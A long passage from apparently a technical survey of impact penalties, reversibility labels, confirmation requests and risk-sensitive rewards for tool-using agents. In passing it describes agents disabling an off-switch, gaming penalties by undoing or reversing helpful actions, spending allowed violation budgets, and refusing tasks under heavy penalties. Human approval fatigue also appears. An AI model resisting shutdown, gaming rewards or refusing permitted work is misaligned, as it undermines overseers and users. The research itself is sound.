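Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. POLAR gives a message that someone has read a 0. Zhai and colleagues think a correction can make up for such a message. That suits small errors, but a tool's label also has to cover serious ones, such as a leaked salary list, so the stricter class is the safer default. Notifications are harder to classify. If an agent edits a shared page and the site emails everyone who follows it, Waghmare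 and Sufi rate only the edit. A reviewer who counts the emails as a disclosure would choose a higher class.

Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. When the program was allowed to restore the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the first edit, it kept the later edit but also left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's, unless both had changed the same line.

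When an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it, deleting the table restored the original database exactly but also destroyed the row. An action that can be undone at first can become harder to undo as the agent continues the task, and a label assigned before the call can't reflect that change.

Waghmare and Sufi count a refundable purchase as R2 only if the remaining loss is limited and the user accepts it. For the printer cartridge, that loss includes return postage and some days without a printer. POLAR can express such losses as a lost share, but someone has to estimate them in advance for each kind of purchase.

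### What a step reward can take from the label

The expected loss from a call depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, and a reversibility label helps in estimating the harm. A mistake in an R0 call needs no repair. One in an R1 call takes a few extra steps to fix, provided that someone notices it before others build on it. For R2, the loss is roughly the fee, the postage and the effort. For R3 and R4, the reward has to count the full harm of the mistake, which the label does not quantify.

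Reversibility doesn't measure severity. Sending a thank-you note to the wrong colleague hardly matters, even though it is irreversible. Mistakenly booking two hundred hotel rooms is compensable but could be ruinous. Waghmare and Sufi say their classes don't replace a judgment of severity, since a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. POLAR's score doesn't measure severity either. A 10% cancellation fee lowers the score equally for a $30 cartridge and a $3,000 flight, although the user loses $3 on the cartridge and $300 on the flight.

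The label also doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. If a step reward subtracted the same amount for every R4 call, it would penalise an agent for sending an email it was told to send, much as POLAR refused returns that customers may have requested. A fixed penalty was good enough in Sokoban, perhaps because every fatal push has the same consequence, one lost level. The consequences of emails, payments and deletions vary far more.

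A developer can still use the label to decide which steps need closer scoring. They could score most R0 calls as ordinary progress, and estimate the chance and size of a mistake only for calls in the higher classes. Web requests would need an exception, because an agent that has read private data can leak it through the address of a page it fetches.

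## How can a penalty measure unwanted change to the world?

A reversibility class shows whether an agent can undo a tool call, but not how much the call changes. Researchers were already trying to measure the amount of change before language models used tools, mostly in small simulated worlds. Their method subtracts an impact penalty from the reward at each step. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives

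$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the task reward, *s<sub>t+1</sub>* is the state after the action, and *s′<sub>t+1</sub>* is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The deviation *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much that deviation costs. The attraction is that a designer doesn't have to think of every vase in the room. They only choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a value for β, though each of these choices can go wrong.

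### Counting the states that an action puts out of reach

A penalty can measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write *R(x;y)* for the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. If every action has only one possible result, *R(x;y)* is γ<sub>r</sub><sup>N</sup>, where *N* is the smallest number of steps from *x* to *y* and γ<sub>r</sub> is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route from *x* to *y*, *R(x;y)* is 0. The unreachability measure is 1 − *R(s<sub>t</sub>;s′<sub>t</sub>)*, where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the current state and *s′<sub>t</sub>* is the baseline state. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, this measure is 0 if the agent can return to the baseline and 1 if it can't.

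This measure gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability instead averages, over every state *z* in the world, how much harder that state has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}=\frac{L(z_1)+L(z_2)+\dots+L(z_n)}{n},\qquad L(z)=\max\{0,\;R(s'_t;z)-R(s_t;z)\}$$

Here *n* is the number of states, and *L(z)* is the loss in reachability of state *z*, or 0 if *z* has become easier to reach.

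Suppose a folder holds two photographs, A and B, and the agent can delete either one for good. This world has four states: both photographs, only A, only B, or neither. The baseline is the full folder, from which the agent can reach all four. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, the two measures give:

| The agent deletes | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | All four | 0 | 0 |
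| **B** | Only A, neither | 1 | (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 |
| **A and B** | Neither | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 |

The second deletion raises the relative reachability deviation, but by less than the first. With ten photographs there are 1,024 states, and deleting *k* of them gives a deviation of 1 − (1/2)<sup>k</sup>. The first deletion adds 0.5, and the other nine together add slightly less. Later deletions add less because each combination of photographs counts as one state, whatever it is worth to the user. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

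If the agent only moves a photograph to a trash folder, every state stays reachable, so the penalty is 0 when γ<sub>r</sub> is 1. When γ<sub>r</sub> is below 1, the move incurs a small penalty because restoring the photograph takes an extra step.

### What should the world be compared with?

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works as long as nobody else changes anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An office agent would likewise have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting an old draft.

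The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere. It causes a different problem when a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can keep receiving a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. The highest-scoring plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent told to renew a web domain before it lapses could likewise renew it, collect the reward and then cancel the renewal.

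To prevent this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change counts once, at the step that causes it, so putting the vase back does not reduce the penalty.

Comparing the two states directly would miss delayed effects. If an agent sets up a rule that deletes old emails every night, no email is missing right after that step. By the time the emails disappear, the baseline includes the rule too, so the comparison shows no difference. The penalty can catch such effects by comparing two simulated futures, one with the latest action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing further.

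The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to undo earlier actions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel it. Similarly, an agent that makes a private file public so that another program can read it gains nothing by making it private again. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that lets the agent undo the steps it took to complete its task but not the result, which they consider an unsolved problem.

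Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a world in which the agent has to move a box out of its way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. These are the worlds in which each combination failed:

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
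|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreachability** | Box | Box, and vase if γ<sub>r</sub> < 1 | Box |
| **Relative reachability** | Sushi | Vase if γ<sub>r</sub> < 1 | None |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these two worlds mainly test whether a penalty makes things worse. With a bad baseline, the score fell to 0. The agent needed a penalty only in the box world, where it scored 0 without one. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because for each combination Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best by a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who could compute that measure could use it as the reward.

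### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn rewards other than its own. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions *R<sub>1</sub>* to *R<sub>N</sub>*, and *Q<sub>i</sub>(s,a)* is the most reward the agent could expect under *R<sub>i</sub>* after taking action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

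$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here λ plays the same role as β, and the denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder, so it changes many of the *Q<sub>i</sub>* at once.

The absolute value means that the penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues chose this so that the agent would be penalized for disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch is a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

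Their main experiment used five gridworlds, with auxiliary rewards drawn at random. Relative reachability ran with the inaction baseline:

| World | Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Options** | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Damage** | Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Correction** | Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
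| **Offset** | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Interference** | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

This doesn't show that goals are better than states. Relative reachability failed Offset because of its baseline and Correction because it counts only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their choices for both. It is more surprising that five random goals were enough, since none of them described a side effect.

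The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned from experience, without a model, disabled the off-switch. It compared acting with waiting just one step, after which it could still disable the switch. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, which uses a discount factor of 0.996, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 250.

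The penalty can also stop an agent from finishing. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly λ. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With just one random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

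### What carries over to real software?

A real computer has too many states to list. Even a folder of 300 files, each either present or deleted, has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. It's also impractical to learn how well an agent could pursue other goals from every state. The inaction baseline requires a second copy of the world in which the agent does nothing, which a resettable environment can provide but a live website can't.

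Lindner and colleagues describe two further obstacles. First, doing nothing isn't always safe. A car crashes if its driver stops steering, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Second, the description of the state has to leave out details such as logs and timestamps, or every click looks like a large change.

Researchers have therefore rarely used impact measures directly to train language model agents. As Kovalenko and Redchych note, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating such agents. Still, some work from 2025 and 2026 keeps parts of the idea.

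The closest substitute is to save the database or files before and after the agent acts and compare the two. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward that depends partly on whether the final database matches the one a reference solution produces. This replaces the inaction baseline with the state the task should lead to, so a requested order is not penalized, while a warranty the agent added without being asked shows up as a difference. But someone has to supply the reference solution, and a correct run can differ from it in harmless ways. *EnvFactory* therefore also compares the tool calls.

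Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, compare states at every step. They train a tutoring agent that keeps files and a profile for each student. In one test before training, a student asked for a handout and help with conditional probability. The agent wrote a good handout but also logged a learning event, which made the system update the student's profile even though the student had submitted no work.

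Their program saves a snapshot of the workspace around every tool call and checks the changes against a private contract for the task, which specifies what may change and in what order. It also replays the system's own update rules, so that it doesn't blame the agent for automatic changes such as new timestamps after a legitimate event. The reward for a run is

$$R=(1-C)\,(0.35\,T+0.35\,P+0.30\,J)$$

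where *T* scores the requested effects, *P* scores the order of the steps, and *J* is a language model's rating of the teaching. *C* is 1 if the agent made any forbidden change and 0 otherwise.

After training, the number of test runs with side-effect failures fell from 84 to 18 out of 180. On explanation tasks, where the agent should leave the profile alone, it passed all 30 runs, up from 13. On diagnostic tasks, where it should read the student's history before updating the profile, it passed 12 of 30 runs both before and after training. Wang and colleagues think that with a single score for the whole run, it is easier for an agent to learn to stop writing than to learn which writes are right. They didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from *C*.

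*C* has the same fault as unreachability, in that the agent receives no further penalty for forbidden changes after the first. The snapshots also record changes that the agent later reverses, so it gains nothing by repairing a mistake. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark with a similar standard, under which every write must fall within what the user authorised, regardless of the final state.

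### Scores from overseers

AUP itself has a version for language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the *Q<sub>i</sub>* with scores *q<sub>i</sub>* from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. For each candidate action, they compute

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where *a<sub>0</sub>* is a cautious default action. The program then picks the candidate with the highest *U(s,a)* − λΔ(*s*,*a*), where *U* is the agent's own score for the action. This doesn't train the agent. It restricts which of its proposals the program carries out.

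After each step, the program also adjusts λ by adding η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed at that step, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η is the step size.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have annotated ethical violations such as stealing. In one game, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty. With a target of 15%, it fell to 12.7% and the game reward stayed about the same, at 55.5 compared with 54.0. With a target of 5%, it fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by an agent that always took the safest action. The method also kept violations close to the target in a test with a coding agent.

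This way of setting λ suits small, frequent harms better than irreversible ones, because λ rises only after a harm happens. With the game's step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen clean steps cancel the increase. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

Other researchers penalise harm or rule-breaking without measuring change. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language model agents do one another favours, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the risky ones from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports on what earlier edits had broken seemed to help agents keep granting favours and find safer ways to do them.

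*RLVP* (2026) subtracts a penalty whenever an agent breaks an explicit rule, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it. The penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold on a benchmark that the paper's small model rarely solved.

### The right cartridge and the wrong one

Lindner and colleagues object that the size of a change is a poor measure of its harm. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent would prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty weight λ eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it allows the toxic waste, so no value of λ gives the right result.

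Ordering the wrong printer cartridge changes the shop's database about as much as ordering the right one. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette to argue that the task reward should outweigh the penalty when the task requires the change.

For the cartridge, this reply is only partly right. Suppose any order carries a penalty of *c*, and ignore discounting. A right order earns 1 − *c* and a wrong one earns −*c*, so the agent should order only if the chance of being right is above *c*. That is better than ordering at any odds, and a *c* of 0.89 would give the same threshold as a loss of 8 for a wrong order. But the penalty gives the agent no extra reason to review the cart. Ordering at once is worth 0.95 − *c* and reviewing first is worth 0.99 − *c*, so the review adds 0.04 whatever *c* is, compared with 0.36 under the loss of 8.

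If an agent adds an unrequested warranty to an order, an impact penalty favours the plain order, because both orders complete the task and the one with the warranty changes more. The penalty can discourage a change made in addition to the task, such as breaking a vase, but not one that replaces the change the user wanted.

Even for the warranty, a β large enough to make the agent untick it can be too large for other tasks. Suppose the deviation is the number of records changed. With a discount of 0.95, the delay from unticking the warranty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.05, so β has to be about 0.05 or more to make unticking worthwhile. But if a user asks the agent to delete 200 old log files for a reward of 1, the agent will refuse unless β is below 0.005.

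Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, which worked in their gridworlds. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be so narrow that a designer lowering it skips from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage.

A contract like Wang and colleagues' avoids this conflict by exempting the changes the task allows. It could also catch the wrong cartridge if it names the right model number. But Wang and colleagues had checks for each of their 1,000 training tasks. A user who asks for a cartridge supplies only a sentence, and a person or model has to work out from it what the agent may change. The contract also doesn't measure how bad a forbidden change is. Under Wang and colleagues' reward, an unrequested reminder and an overwritten file both bring the score to 0.

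## How large should the penalty be, and when should the agent ask first?

An unrequested reminder and an overwritten file do very different amounts of damage, so giving both the same penalty would make it too large or too small for at least one of them. A developer can instead set a penalty for each kind of mistake, in the same units as the reward for finishing the task. The developer can then use these penalties to work out when the agent should interrupt the user and ask.

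### Chance of error times loss

Suppose a right action is worth 1, *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, and *L* is the loss if it is. The expected-loss penalty is *pL*, and the action is worth

$$(1-p)-pL=1-p(1+L)$$

With *L* = 8, this gives the earlier printer cartridge figures of 0.55 for ordering straight away and 0.91 for ordering after a review.

A developer could subtract 8 from the reward for every run in which the order turns out to be wrong. Or, each time the agent places an order, they could subtract the expected loss, which is 0.40 for a hasty order and 0.08 for a reviewed one. Doing both would count the loss twice. If the estimates of *p* are right, the two methods subtract the same amount on average. Subtracting the expected loss lets the agent learn something from every order, including the 95% of hasty ones that happen to be fine. But it requires a model that can estimate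 *p* before the click, for example by comparing the cart with the request, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the reward.

### A third option

The agent can also send a confirmation request. Suppose this costs 0.1 for the user's time, and the user always answers correctly and fixes the cart if it's wrong. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, whatever *p* is. With *c* as the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

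$$p>\frac{c}{1+L}=\frac{0.1}{9}\approx 1.1\%$$

An order placed without review is wrong 5% of the time, so the agent should ask first. After a review, the chance of error is 1% and ordering is worth 0.91, so the agent doesn't need to ask. But a penalty of only 0.02 for the extra review step would make it better to ask straight away.

Agents don't usually decide this way. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system where people work alongside agents, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions marked "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. The marks reflect what an action might do, but not how likely the action is to be a mistake.

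*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to handle sensitive requests by rewarding them only if they ask for confirmation and then follow the answer. But the simulated user answers "yes" or "no" at random, so the answer doesn't indicate whether the action was right, and the reward doesn't account for any loss the action causes. The agent can therefore learn which kinds of request to ask about, but not when asking is worthwhile. After training, the agents asked in nearly all of the sensitive test cases, but the larger model's score on a public tool-calling benchmark fell from 95.5 to 68.5.

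### Users who stop reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

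In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

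If the user catches only a share *k* of the wrong orders, asking is worth 1 − *c* − *p*(1 − *k*)(1 + *L*), and the threshold for asking rises to *c*/(*k*(1 + *L*)). For the cartridge:

| Share of wrong orders the user catches | Ask if the chance of error exceeds | Value of asking about a hasty order |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1.1% | 0.90 |
| **17%** | 6.5% | 0.53 |
| **13.6%** | 8.2% | 0.51 |
| **5%** | 22% | 0.47 |

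Ordering without asking is worth 0.55, so asking first is worse at any of the three lower rates. Asking about a hasty order is worthwhile only if the user catches more than 22% of wrong orders. A shopper might well do better than that, since a cart with a picture and a price is easier to read than a shell command. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that people read some requests.

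The burden of asking isn't fixed either, because each question makes the user less attentive to later ones. If the catch rate drops evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. If 50 more hasty orders follow, one early question adds another 0.05 in missed mistakes, about half its direct burden. Even a policy like Waghmare and Sufi's, with about 1.6 approvals per run, would reach 50 prompts after about 30 tasks.

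People who review agents' code show a similar pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers on GitHub. The approval rate for agents' contributions rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first and last tenth of reviews. Over the same period, reviewers in the same projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so they hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the figures best, but they didn't measure code quality, and better code from agents would also earn more approvals and fewer comments.

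Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. A developer who treats every approval as proof that the action was right would therefore label some mistakes as correct. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have stopped approving each step because they watch the whole run instead.

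### When a check isn't good enough

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, proves a rule for when to ask a user whose answers are sometimes wrong. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the agent should ask only when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The proof requires wrong answers to be equally likely in both directions, but a tired user approves wrong orders much more often than they refuse right ones, so the calculation with *k* fits approval fatigue better.

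If the loss is large enough, an unreliable check isn't worth making. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saved a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can post routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If it can't, it shouldn't send the parcel.

The cartridge shows how this works. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time, whether the order is right or wrong, and the agent drops any order that the checker rejects. With a 5% chance of error and a cost of 0.1 for the check, the three options are worth:

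- **Order now:** 0.95 − 0.05*L*
- **Check first:** 0.755 − 0.005*L*
- **Give up:** 0

The agent should order at once if the loss *L* is below about 4.3, check first if it's between 4.3 and 151, and give up without checking if it's higher. Wang and colleagues prove that the best choice changes in this order as the loss grows, although the middle stage disappears if checking is too burdensome. They also show that a check is useful only if its result can change what the agent does. A prompt that the user always approves therefore takes time without any benefit.

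One gate estimates the chance of error from features such as a memory's age and source. It uses the model's stated confidence as just one input, because models tend to be overconfident. In a test where many memories were out of date, acting without checks led to harm in 68.8% of cases, checking everything reduced this to 28.0%, and the gate reduced it to 7.0%. However, the gate let only 44% of actions go ahead, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything.

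### A limit instead of a price

A developer may find it hard to say what a wrong order costs but easy to say how many are acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process is a way to train an agent under such a limit. The agent maximises its expected reward, *J<sub>R</sub>*, while keeping its expected harm, *J<sub>C</sub>*, at or below a limit *d*. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the training procedure turns the limit into a price that it keeps adjusting:

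$$\text{maximise } J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\}$$

The multiplier λ rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it, at a speed set by η. Overman and Bayati adjust their λ in the same way, but they do it while the agent is working, so the harm has already reached someone. If λ is adjusted during training instead, the harm can stay inside a resettable environment.

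Suppose the reward counts only progress, with a discount of 0.95, and the developer allows wrong orders in 2% of tasks. Ordering at once earns slightly more than reviewing first, so the best policy within the limit still orders without reviewing about a quarter of the time. The multiplier, which is the penalty for each wrong order, settles at about 0.23, where the two options are equally good. This is only the smallest penalty that keeps the agent within the limit, and the user still loses 8 from each wrong order.

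Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, saw an agent use up its allowance in this way. They allowed an agent in a small grid world to break each of two rules, one of which was to stay off lava, in 1% of cases, and its violation rates rose towards that limit during training. They count this as a success because the agent is no more cautious than necessary, but a developer who wants as few deleted databases as possible might prefer a more cautious agent.

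Their main result concerns GRPO, a common way to train language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group finish the task, but one also deletes a file, which reduces its reward by λ. That attempt scores −2.65 and the others score +0.38, whether λ is 0.01 or 100, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to λ. The same happens to a fixed loss, so the agent can't learn from such a group that one mistake is worse than another.

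Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising reward and harm separately before combining them, which gives the deletion a score of −2.65λ. But they record each harm only as yes or no, so a $30 mistake and a $3,000 mistake count the same unless the developer sets separate limits.

They also trained a model to plan driving routes, with a target of staying on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. On new real scenes, this training raised the share from 78.9% to 92.8%, still well short of the target. When they combined reward and harm before standardising, the share was 88.7%.

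Researchers disagree about whether multipliers are better than fixed penalties. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot models, uses a multiplier because results with a fixed penalty depend on a hand-chosen weight. Its limit applies to the most harmful outcomes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a multiplier doesn't guarantee safety, so it uses a fixed weight that takes effect only when expected harm exceeds a limit. This limit holds only on average, so individual outputs can exceed it.

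There is less work on agents that call tools. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions, is closely related. It applies the method of Girgis and colleagues to language model agents and blocks any action that isn't admissible at the current step.

### Penalising the worst cases

A 1% chance of losing 100 and a certain loss of 1 have the same average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them by averaging only the worst outcomes. The worst 5% of cases average a loss of 20 for the gamble, since one case in five loses 100 and the other four lose nothing, and a loss of 1 for the certain loss. If *Z* is the total reward of a run and α is the share of worst cases to count, then

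$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\nu}\Big\{\nu-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\nu-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over runs, and the best ν is the cut-off between the worst cases and the rest. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers have added CVaR to language model training so that a model scores well on average and also avoids very bad responses.

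For the cartridge, with a user who always answers correctly, CVaR changes the recommendation:

| | Average | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Order now** | 0.55 | −8 |
| **Review, then order** | 0.91 | −0.8 |
| **Ask** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Give up** | 0 | 0 |

On average, ordering after a review is slightly better than asking. In the worst 5% of cases, asking is far better, and if there is no user to ask, giving up is better than ordering, even after a review. These rankings depend heavily on the percentage chosen. In the worst 20% of cases, a reviewed order scores 0.55, so ordering is again better than giving up.

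### Harms too rare to train on

If an agent causes a harm in 1% of its runs, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will include at least one case (1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>). In the other 92%, no rollout causes the harm, so comparing them can't teach the agent to avoid it. A larger penalty can't make up for this if the procedure divides by the standard deviation. CVaR doesn't help much either, because the worst 5% of eight rollouts is less than half a rollout.

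The problem gets worse as training succeeds. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, which happens less and less often, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They demonstrated this with a small model that had to continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (pieces of words), which is short enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

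Their remedy is to train a second model to find bad outputs that the first might still produce. During its normal training, the first model also learns to make those outputs less likely. In the same test, the probability of a swear word kept falling, and the average reward was nearly identical. Each training step takes roughly twice as much computation.

Using a second model to search for harmful actions should be harder with tool calls than with text, where a bad sentence is bad in any context. "Place order" is wrong only if the cart is wrong, so the second model would also have to reach a state where the cart is wrong. Because it would be searching for harmful actions, this is acceptable only where nothing real can happen. An expected-loss penalty avoids the search if another model can estimate the chance of a mistake, because the agent then receives a small penalty for the risk in every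 run.

### Why reward shaping can't express a risk penalty

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved the guarantee behind potential-based shaping, which is that rewarding changes in a measure of progress leaves the best policy unchanged. The measure, or potential Φ, gives every state a number, and the developer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*.

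Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, which is a drawback for a risk penalty because the penalty is meant to change it. Suppose the potential Φ is −8 once a wrong order exists and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The agent loses 8 when it places the wrong order, but gets the 8 back when the run ends because the potential has to return to 0. Every run's total reward stays the same, and so does any measure of the worst cases based on those totals. If the developer leaves out the final +8, the penalty works, but only because it changes the goal.

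Shaping can still help once the loss is part of the task's reward. If the potential is the negative of the expected future loss, the agent loses reward when it puts the wrong cartridge in the cart and regains it when it takes the cartridge out. The agent then gets feedback while the mistake is still easy to fix.

### Insuring each tool call

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging for risk the way an insurer would. Every action with an outside effect has a safe default that someone has fixed in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The price of the action, which Chen calls a toll, is

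$$\text{toll}=\rho(\text{loss if the agent acts})-\rho(\text{loss under the safe default})$$

where ρ is a measure of risk. A program runs the action only if a cautious estimate of the toll fits the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, uses the safe default or asks a person.

Chen's reference choice for ρ is (1/*b*) ln 𝔼[*e*<sup>*bX*</sup>], where *X* is the loss and a larger *b* gives more weight to large losses. In the example of a hasty cartridge order, the safe default is a draft order, which loses nothing. The toll for the hasty order is 0.59 if *b* is 0.1 and 5.01 if *b* is 1, compared with an expected loss of 0.40.

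This measure is also consistent over time. If one plan will look at least as safe as another tomorrow, whatever happens in between, it looks at least as safe today. Recalculating CVaR at every step can violate this, so an agent might start a plan and then reject its next step without a new reason.

The paper gives short proof sketches for four main results, each of which depends on substantial assumptions:

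| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| **The toll is well defined** | Someone has fixed the safe default, the risk measure, the agent's later behaviour and the possible models of the environment. Other choices give other tolls. |
| **Splitting an action doesn't make it cheaper** | All the parts fall under one account, such as a company's refunds over a set period, and the loss depends only on the total there. |
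| **An irreversible action has a positive price** | The action can cause a loss that no later step can fully repair, and the risk measure is sensitive to that loss. |
| **Total tolls stay within the budget, with high probability** | The cautious estimates are all high enough, with that same probability. |

The result about splitting uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping. Each toll is the potential after the action minus the potential before it, so five $20 refunds incur the same total toll as one $100 refund. Unlike in shaping, no final term cancels that total. The result about irreversible actions follows almost directly from its assumptions. The budget guarantee is the most useful of the four results, but the whole statistical problem then lies in making the estimates, and rare losses are the hardest to estimate.

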